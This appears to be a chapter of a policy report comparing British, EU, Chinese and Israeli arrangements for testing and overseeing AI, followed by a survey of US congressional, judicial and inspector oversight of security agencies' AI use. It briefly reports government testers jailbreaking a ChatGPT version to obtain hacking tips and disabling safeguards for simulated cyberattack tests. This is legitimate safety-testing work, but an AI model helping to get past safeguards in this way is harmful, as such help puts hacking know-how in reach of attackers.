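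## How Britain, the European Union, China and Israel divide authority over AI

The American government can pressure frontier developers partly because most of the leading ones are American. Britain and Israel have no comparable leverage over them. The European Union can bar a model from its market, and China has its own developers. These differences affect who can test or restrict advanced models, perhaps as much as how each government divides the work between civilians and security agencies.

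### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has civilians test frontier models. Its AI Security Institute was founded in November 2023 and belonged to the science ministry until July 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute reports such problems to the developer, which tries to fix them, but the institute has no regulatory power to order a fix.

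In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. He also set up a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute already worked with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Later that year GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director. Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser on AI, has since replaced him.

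The institute kept publishing after this change, though its agenda narrowed and securitisation theory would suggest more secrecy. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In December 2025 it released a public assessment based on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

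In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly published a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Officials had reportedly told CAISI six weeks earlier to pause its public reports, so the joint publication supports the guess that the pause covered only American models.

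The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it with selected agencies and companies, so outsiders don't know whether the published results are typical.

Money helps explain why Britain can rely on civilians. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That comparison is not quite fair, since CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not attribute to it. But British ministers clearly have a source of expertise outside GCHQ, whereas NIST lacked such independent expertise when it signed its 1989 agreement with the NSA. techUK's *Budget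 Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of the autumn Budget, lists another £120 million for the institute.

### Access that depends on Washington

The institute can test models before release only if developers agree. In September 2026 their cooperation began to look fragile. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

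Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Politico, which broke the story, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. That office is civilian, so American civilian officials were limiting what their British counterparts could find out. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it still allowed some early access, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

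Access had at least partly returned by October. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He also said that a country using other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Woodward and Rogoyski likewise warn that the United States can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and using some open-weight models as a hedge.

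Britain also depends on the developers commercially. The Budget's new biosecurity programme comes with up to £200 million, about three times the institute's annual funding, in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This support is for a different programme, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose products the institute tests.

If the institute judged a model too dangerous to release, ministers would have to find a general law that applied. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Britain still has no comprehensive AI statute and that the government has rejected an emergency "kill switch". Narayan promised in October to legislate where necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement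 contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### What Parliament can see

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes this as part of an effort to speed up the use of AI. *AI to power change at the heart of government* places the institute in a new office alongside the prime minister's staff and a taskforce charged with using AI for growth. Narayan leads that taskforce and speaks for the institute in public. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, he also announced a contract in December to help British troops use AI at the front. The move probably strengthens civilian control, because the institute is now closer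 to the prime minister, but it could weaken the institute's independence if unwelcome test results interfere with the growth plans.

Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained in September that his Commons committee had asked to meet the institute in July and got no confirmation for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away. The delay and the choice of date may have been ordinary disorganisation during a reshuffle, but the committee had no obvious way to get a faster reply.

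A separate body, the Intelligence and Security Committee, oversees the security agencies. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. They see highly classified material and question ministers and agency heads. The agencies may ask for deletions from a report before publication, and the committee marks each deletion with asterisks. Its 2015 report on privacy helped bring about the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which sets out the agencies' surveillance powers.

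It has also shrunk while the bodies it watches have grown. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) gives these figures:

| | 2013 | Latest in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's budget | £1.84 million | £1.363 million (2025/26) |
| Committee's staff posts | 15.1 | 9 (2024/25) |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation's staff | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat's staff | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
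| Home Office security group's staff | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The organisations the committee oversees now spend £3 billion a year more than they did in 2014. The committee also complained that its staff worked for the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, and had come under "exceptional pressure" there. No prime minister met the committee between December 2014 and March 2025, the end of the period the report covers. Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, was more cooperative. In April, Jarvis (2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*) told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff and was reviewing the memorandum that defines the committee's remit.

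That memorandum names seven intelligence and security bodies, and the AI Security Institute isn't one of them. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office doesn't change this by itself. The committee had already objected that the Investment Security Unit, which vets foreign takeovers, remained outside its oversight after moving there. So if the institute and GCHQ assess a model together, the intelligence committee can question GCHQ about the secret part of the work. The institute answers to ordinary committees that cannot routinely handle secrets, so no single committee is well placed to compare the two accounts.

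Even when the committee investigates, the public may learn nothing. In May 2021 it began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing. Starmer (2026) announced in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that he had received its report on 5 January 2026 and that the government had replied on 6 March. Neither document is public. Andrew Tyrie, a former MP who has long campaigned on the subject, argued in a June report that successive governments had restricted the committee so severely that it could not establish the truth about Britain's part in the secret transfer of terrorism suspects. The APPG on Extraordinary Rendition's *Give Parliament’s security watchdog teeth* (2026) summarises his case.

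### The European Union's law and its exemption

Of the four legislatures, only the European Union's has passed a general law on frontier models. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in many American proposals. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

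The developer therefore does most of the testing. The AI Office, a civilian unit of the Commission, reviews the developer's documents and can run its own evaluation if they are inadequate or a panel of scientists issues an alert. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, under the Act's timetable, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A developer can work out in advance whether the law covers its model and where to appeal, so the Act does well on two of the questions De Mooy raised about the American framework. It does less well on publication. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, and developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the detailed safety documents go mainly to the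 AI Office.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which limited how far legislators could regulate these uses. Member governments also wanted a broad exemption. In January 2025 the journalism group Investigate Europe, citing records of closed negotiations, reported that France had pushed for one.

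The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells a frontier model to the public and also supplies it to a defence ministry, the public sales keep the model under the Act, so the company must still test it and report on it. The ministry's own targeting or surveillance system built on that model is exempt, but if the ministry later lends the system to the police to fight ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. The Act also forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places except for a few listed purposes, but an intelligence service acting for national security faces no such ban under EU law.

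AI that the EU's AI Act exempts on national security grounds is still subject to other laws that bind intelligence services, including the European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they ordered telephone companies to keep customers' data. The AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", which looks like an attempt to avoid a similar ruling, though only the court can decide whether it succeeds.

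The remaining oversight is national and varies by country. In the Netherlands an independent board must approve the most intrusive surveillance before it starts, and its refusals are binding. In Germany a council of senior judges has been responsible for approving the foreign intelligence service's bulk interception since 2022, after the constitutional court struck down the earlier rules. These bodies examine how data is collected more than the software that later analyses it, so an AI model could escape close inspection even where interception law is strict.

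Member states can also divide the testing of models differently from Brussels, as France does. Its national institute for evaluating AI, created in 2025, brings together existing laboratories. The institute is jointly directed by the business ministry's enterprise directorate and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister. The French defence ministry also has a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading developer, to use its models.

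### China: the party, the regulator and the army

China's National Defence Law places the armed forces under the Communist Party's leadership. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, is both a party and a state organ, with the same name and members in each role. Xi Jinping, a civilian, chairs it. His control looks firm by Desch's test of who prevails in a dispute. By the end of January 2026, expulsions and investigations had removed or sidelined five of the six generals who joined the commission with him in 2022.

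The Cyberspace Administration of China, a separate civilian regulator, deals with models offered to the public. In 2023, it and six other agencies, including the police ministry, issued rules for generative AI. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, developers were expected to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. When assessors sampled 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

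China's rules don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public, so they don't cover the army's own systems. The regulator is civilian only in that soldiers don't run it. It is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, so the same leadership directs the regulator and the army.

Since the mid-2010s, Xi has promoted a national strategy called "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and universities are supposed to contribute to military technology, and the army's research is supposed to help the economy. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The law gives the state the power to demand help but does not show how often the state uses it. American officials nonetheless often infer that every Chinese AI company in effect works for the army.

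Procurement records are better evidence of who supplies China's army. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and established research institutes won the most work. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Many private firms therefore serve the army, usually small or specialised ones. The notices omit secret contracts, which may matter most, and don't measure how useful the products were. In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that bureaucratic barriers had kept China's military-civil fusion strategy well short of its ambitions.

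The evidence on frontier developers is weaker. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting the Chinese military and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that the company cooperated, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and anyone can install the models. For example, Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, in violation of Meta's terms of use.

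Civilian oversight in China comes mainly from the party, whose inspectors, auditors and powerful anti-corruption commission can end a general's career. In Feaver's terms these are police patrols, but China has few fire alarms, because journalists, courts and legislators need the party's tolerance to raise one and voters cannot remove the party. Xi can therefore learn through a purge whether an AI contract was corrupt without the public learning that the contract existed. China's civilian leaders command the army more completely than many elected governments do, but this is not civilian control in the full sense because no electorate chose them.

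### Israel's defence establishment and a supplier's refusal

Israel's army answers by law to an elected government, but it has unusual influence over the advice that government receives. Yoram Peri's *Generals in the Cabinet Room* (2006) argued that ministers relied on the army's planning and intelligence staffs because civilian bodies had no equivalent. AI policy has followed the same pattern. In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general, and Eviatar Matania, who had founded the government's cyber directorate, to lead work on a national AI plan. The Defence Ministry's research directorate sits with civilian agencies on the forum behind the national AI programme. In 2025 the government chose a reserve brigadier general, Erez Askal, to run a new AI directorate in the prime minister's office.

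People also carry this influence into business. The army's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, picks technically gifted conscripts, and its veterans have founded or led many of the country's security companies, including Check Point. Veterans also return to the army as reservists, and the Guardian reported in 2025 that the unit had used such people to build a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. Unlike the American revolving door, conscription moves people between the army and industry without anyone having to lobby. So many Israeli engineers have served in Unit 8200 that a background there is weak evidence of capture.

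Israel has no civilian body with a substantial public record of testing frontier models. Its 2023 policy on AI regulation left AI to existing regulators and favoured voluntary standards. The Defence Ministry licenses exports of military and surveillance technology, which can include AI. A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, hears from the intelligence services in secret, and the State Comptroller audits them but may withhold findings. A military censor reviews news on security before publication. *+972 Magazine* reported that the censor banned 1,635 articles in 2024 and cut parts of 6,265 more.

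The best-documented case of a supplier restricting an intelligence agency began with press reports. In August 2025 the Guardian, *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft, which had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza, opened a second review. It examined its own business records, such as how much storage the Defence Ministry used in the Netherlands, but did not read the stored material, to protect customer privacy. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the records supported parts of the reporting and that the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry. He explained that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass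 surveillance of civilians".

Microsoft thus did something Anthropic could not have done with Claude Gov, which ran on the Pentagon's systems beyond the company's reach. But Microsoft learned of the problem only through journalists and their sources, and its own employees had been protesting for months. The effect was also limited. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials said the cutoff did no operational harm, though they had reason to say so whether or not it was true. Microsoft continued to supply other services to Israel.

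Other contracts may not allow even this. The same three outlets reported in October 2025 that Nimbus, Israel's large cloud contract with Google and Amazon, forbids the companies from suspending service even if the government breaks their ordinary terms of use. NSPM-11 now calls for similar protection for American agencies.

### Institutional design and political systems

| | Who tests advanced models | Who can restrict them | What is public | Who oversees the security side |
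|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Civilian institute, with developers' consent | Ministers, under general laws | Selected test results | Parliamentary committee, commissioners and courts |
| European Union | Developers, with checks by the AI Office | European Commission | List of riskiest models; training summaries | Each member state |
| China | Developers and the internet regulator | Regulator and party leadership | Names of registered services | The party itself |
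| Israel | No established civilian tester | Existing regulators; Defence Ministry for exports | Policy papers, some audits | Knesset subcommittee, State Comptroller and courts |

Britain and the United States are both democracies, and their signals-intelligence agencies work closely together. Yet Britain gave model testing to a civilian institute that publishes some results, while the American government gave the decisive judgement to the NSA and kept the benchmark secret. The choice must therefore depend more on institutional design than on democracy or the nature of the technology. Funding is part of that design, and an American civilian tester with Britain's budget would be harder to ignore. Britain's experience doesn't settle whether a second laboratory strengthens ministers against an intelligence agency, because there is no public case in which the institute and GCHQ disagreed.

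The political system matters more once an overseer has found a problem. The British committee could accuse the prime minister's department in print of undermining it, and later won a promise of more money. Israeli reporters could embarrass an intelligence unit despite the censor. No Chinese body, however well staffed, could safely do the same to Xi. The European case is mixed because the Commission has the strongest written powers over companies but almost none over the agencies that buy from them.

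These comparisons are based on limited information about the agencies. The British institute's exchanges with GCHQ are mostly secret, EU governments don't have to register the systems they exempt, and the contracts China publishes don't include classified ones. Much of what outsiders know about Israel's military AI comes from leaks, some of which the army disputes. None of the four is known to publish a full list of the AI models its intelligence services use.

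## What Congress, the courts and inspectors have done

In the United States, Congress can subpoena officials and deny them funding, judges can strike down orders, and inspectors general can read classified files. During 2026 they used these powers sparingly on the security agencies' AI work, and seldom changed much when they did.

### Two letters about CAISI

Members of Congress usually start with a letter, which any member can send but officials don't have to answer. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its tests. The letter was friendly (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise but argued that CAISI's published findings helped outside researchers and steered companies away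 from unsafe Chinese models. He asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible" and set no deadline.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was sharper. In a letter of 13 August on the site of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until 1 September to justify the removal of two directors, the deletion of documents about testing agreements and the block on publishing. He also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI plan had told it to study. (He overstated one point, describing Chris Fall as ousted although the same letter says that Fall resigned.)

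The two men were defending CAISI, the civilian tester, but its position had not improved by November, whatever replies they received. Neither asked how the NSA set its threshold or how many models had crossed it.

Khanna could not compel an answer because the majority party controls the committees that issue subpoenas, and Democrats are in the minority until January. A committee chairman can get more information. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers.

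Democrats have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to The Legal 500. They have not settled who would oversee AI. The intelligence committees can question the NSA about its classified tests, while the science and commerce committees deal with CAISI. A joint committee, like the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946, could compare the NSA's tests with CAISI's work. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported such a committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on it. In the House, Lau and colleagues note, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

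### Bills before Congress

Unlike a letter, a statute would bind the agencies, but any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | Main requirements | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act | Large developers publish risk plans and hire licensed auditors; the commerce secretary may suspend a dangerous model | Sent to two House committees in July; one sponsor is rewriting it |
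| AI Security and Innovation Act | New testing tasks for CAISI | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Limits on AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Introduced in the Senate in June |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | AI contractors report security practices and incidents to the Pentagon | Introduced in the Senate in October |
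| National Defense Authorization Act, Senate version | Human control, testing and incident records for military AI; three outright bans | Committee approved it in June; final text under negotiation on 1 December |
| National Defense Authorization Act, House version | Reporting of AI incidents; an updated policy on autonomous weapons | Passed the House in July; same negotiation |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI policy can last only if both parties write it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would put CAISI into law and have it certify private auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire these auditors. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would also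 override state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan had already faced heavy criticism for this idea.

In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on that draft. According to a BillTrack50 summary, the bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lutnick had no such clear power when he took Fable 5 off the market, and one jailbreak might not have met that standard. But the duties the summary lists fall on developers, so Congress would learn little about how the NSA tests models or what agencies do with them. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

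The unanimous vote for the AI Security and Innovation Act showed support for CAISI but offered less practical help. House Science Committee records show that members gave the centre more work, such as tracking AI systems that do AI research. But Obernolte withdrew amendments that would have raised its authorised funding to $100 million, ten times its reported budget, and let it hire enough technical experts to do its job.

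Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the military bill on 2 June. MeriTalk reports that, besides the limits in the table, the bill would require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the department would also have to notify Congress about some of these capabilities, but could delay the notice if immediate disclosure would endanger national security.

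In October Gillibrand joined the Republican Jim Banks on a bill that would impose reporting requirements on companies with Pentagon AI deals, generally those worth $100 million or more. Each company would have to tell the department who has access to its model weights, report a theft of weights or similar incident within 72 hours, and report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days it would have to certify that its information was still accurate. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Gillibrand's warning about the lack of "commonsense guardrails". The reports would help civilian officials supervise their suppliers, but they would go to the Pentagon and would not cover its own conduct.

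### The defence authorisation act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so legislators attach to it measures that could not pass on their own. The Senate committee's version draws mainly on a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require commanders to be able to supervise an AI-enabled weapon, understand the setting in which it operates and stop it. It would also ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from certain domestic surveillance, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Just Security points out that an earlier bill would have let the defence secretary waive the ban on lethal force, and that the committee left the waiver out.

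The committee gave much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose staff Hegseth had already halved. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the administration wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, and that the committee's text gives Americans less specific protections against surveillance than rival Democratic proposals did.

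The two chambers differ most over who writes the rules. On 5 June Trump told the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. The House version lists subjects the revision must cover but mostly leaves the substance to the department. A Senate provision by Mark Kelly, a Democrat, would write the directive's 2023 version into law, Small Wars Journal reports, so the secretary could no longer loosen it alone.

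*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate version also restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty is small, but most reporting duties carry none.

The House passed its version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill on 22 July. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, citing Trump's military actions in Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*), so its AI rules may depend on a spending dispute. Those rules also would not change how the NSA judges commercial models, since they deal with weapons, targeting and the department's own systems.

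### Deference and state secrets

Courts can give the executive binding orders, but judges have long hesitated to second-guess it on security. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that an appeals board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had judged the risk correctly, because predicting who might endanger secrets takes experience that outsiders lack. Government lawyers could make the same argument about predicting what an AI model might do. But the Court said this reluctance applies "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could tell judges to review security judgments more closely.

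The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit altogether. It rests mainly on *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The Court ruled that the head of the department must personally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and may accept the claim without seeing the document.

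The daughter of one victim found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, and contained little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case. The government replied that even details of how the aircraft worked could have been sensitive in 1953, and the judges found no fraud. The case doesn't prove that officials lied, but it shows that a valid rule can also hide negligence.

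A developer that wanted to contest the NSA's secret threshold would meet several obstacles before a judge got as far as deference:

1. It might not know that the NSA had designated its model.
2. It would have to show an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared NSA surveillance, because they could not show that the agency had intercepted them or was certain to. A voluntary review also may not harm anyone in a way the law recognises.
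3. It would need a law to sue under, since Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights.
4. It would have to argue that the result was unreasonable without seeing the test.

A compulsory order is easier to fight. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before President Obama ordered it to sell wind farms near a Navy site. That right would help an AI developer if the government's evidence included news reports and technical papers, but not if it consisted entirely of a classified benchmark. Anthropic's partial success against the Pentagon likewise depended on emails and memoranda that the government had to produce.

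Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee in June that AI adds a second layer of secrecy. When an agency uses a commercial model, the company keeps the training data confidential and the agency classifies how it uses the model, so a person harmed by an error may never find out that a model was involved.

### Inspectors and auditors

Inspectors general can read records that plaintiffs cannot, but they can only make recommendations. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters or operational plans on security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly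 because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

The Pentagon inspector's office continued its work. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the office had evaluated the department's programme for reducing civilian casualties and found that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. During 2025, the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders avoid such casualties, had fallen from 40 to nine. Two defence officials told The Intercept in July that the centre still had nine staff.

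The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress. It has more than 3,000 staff, and only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though the cut did not become law. GAO published a framework for auditing AI in 2021, and found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. But intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO's audits of their core work.

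The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes and held a public forum on AI in 2024. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving one. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without a quorum it cannot formally approve a report or open an investigation. A district judge found that removing two of them was unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. Even a full board might lack authority over the NSA's testing of commercial models, because its statute concerns efforts to protect the country from terrorism.

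### The strike on a school in Minab

The clearest test of after-the-fact oversight concerns the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the war's first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces the local prosecutor's list of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.

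The government has published almost nothing about it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that four months after the strike, the administration had neither accepted blame nor released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. The formal investigation began in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October, says that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The findings were still unpublished in late November.

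What the public knows about the causes therefore comes from leaks, which disagree about AI:

- Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI.
- The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, named an analyst's note about changes at the site, which others missed, and computer systems that did not exchange data.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who rejected the early speculation about AI.

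These accounts can be reconciled. Palantir's Maven system gave commanders a single picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If its records still listed the building as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and still passed on the mistake. A person who trusted the list would have had less reason to look for the note. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, a figure the investigators should have.

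The companies whose models were involved can't settle the question. Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into it. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The public learned that xAI's Grok had also supported strikes through Maven only because a Pentagon official said so in a sworn declaration filed in June in a lawsuit against xAI.

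Members of Congress repeatedly pressed the Pentagon about the Minab school strike but did not secure the release of its report. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth soon after the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand in July. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited Minab, and on 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again.

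The House defence bill contains a clause by Representative Sara Jacobs that would make the Pentagon submit its final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it can postpone the deadline by calling the work unfinished. A fixed calendar date, with an interim report if the work was not finished, would prevent this. The clause would also send the final report to the committee, not the public. The Senate draft has its own language to force the release of this and other investigations. The officials reportedly delaying the report answer to a civilian secretary, so civilian control is not in doubt here.

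### Proposals for repair

Reformers mostly want four things: unclassified statistics, notice to Congress, a way to appeal, and expiry dates.

Security officials could object to publishing statistics on reviews because small numbers can reveal which models were designated. If developers release six powerful models in a quarter and the NSA reports one designation, rivals and foreign spies can probably guess which model it was. Publishing a yearly figure, as De Mooy proposed, or a range would mostly avoid this problem. The intelligence agencies have published the number of foreign surveillance targets every year since 2014, and have disclosed that in 2023 the government reported 39 secretly held software flaws to manufacturers. They did not disclose how many flaws they kept, which would be more useful to know. Guariglia argues that keeping flaws secret is becoming less worthwhile because AI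 makes others more likely to find them.

Notice to Congress would address cases such as the reported secret pause in work on encryption, where it is unclear whether any committee knew. Presidents already have to tell the intelligence committees about covert operations, and a delay clause like Gillibrand's can cover emergencies. Both points counter the usual objection that legislators leak and that reporting takes time in a crisis. A bigger weakness is that briefed members can't tell anyone else. The committees knew about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records for years before a leak opened it to public debate.

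It is hard to find someone to judge the evidence in an appeal who is independent and has clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark, while agencies keep the final decision and NIST publishes criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and take no money from developers. But many of them depend on Defense Department contracts, so they may be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. The extra step would also use up part of a 30-day review.

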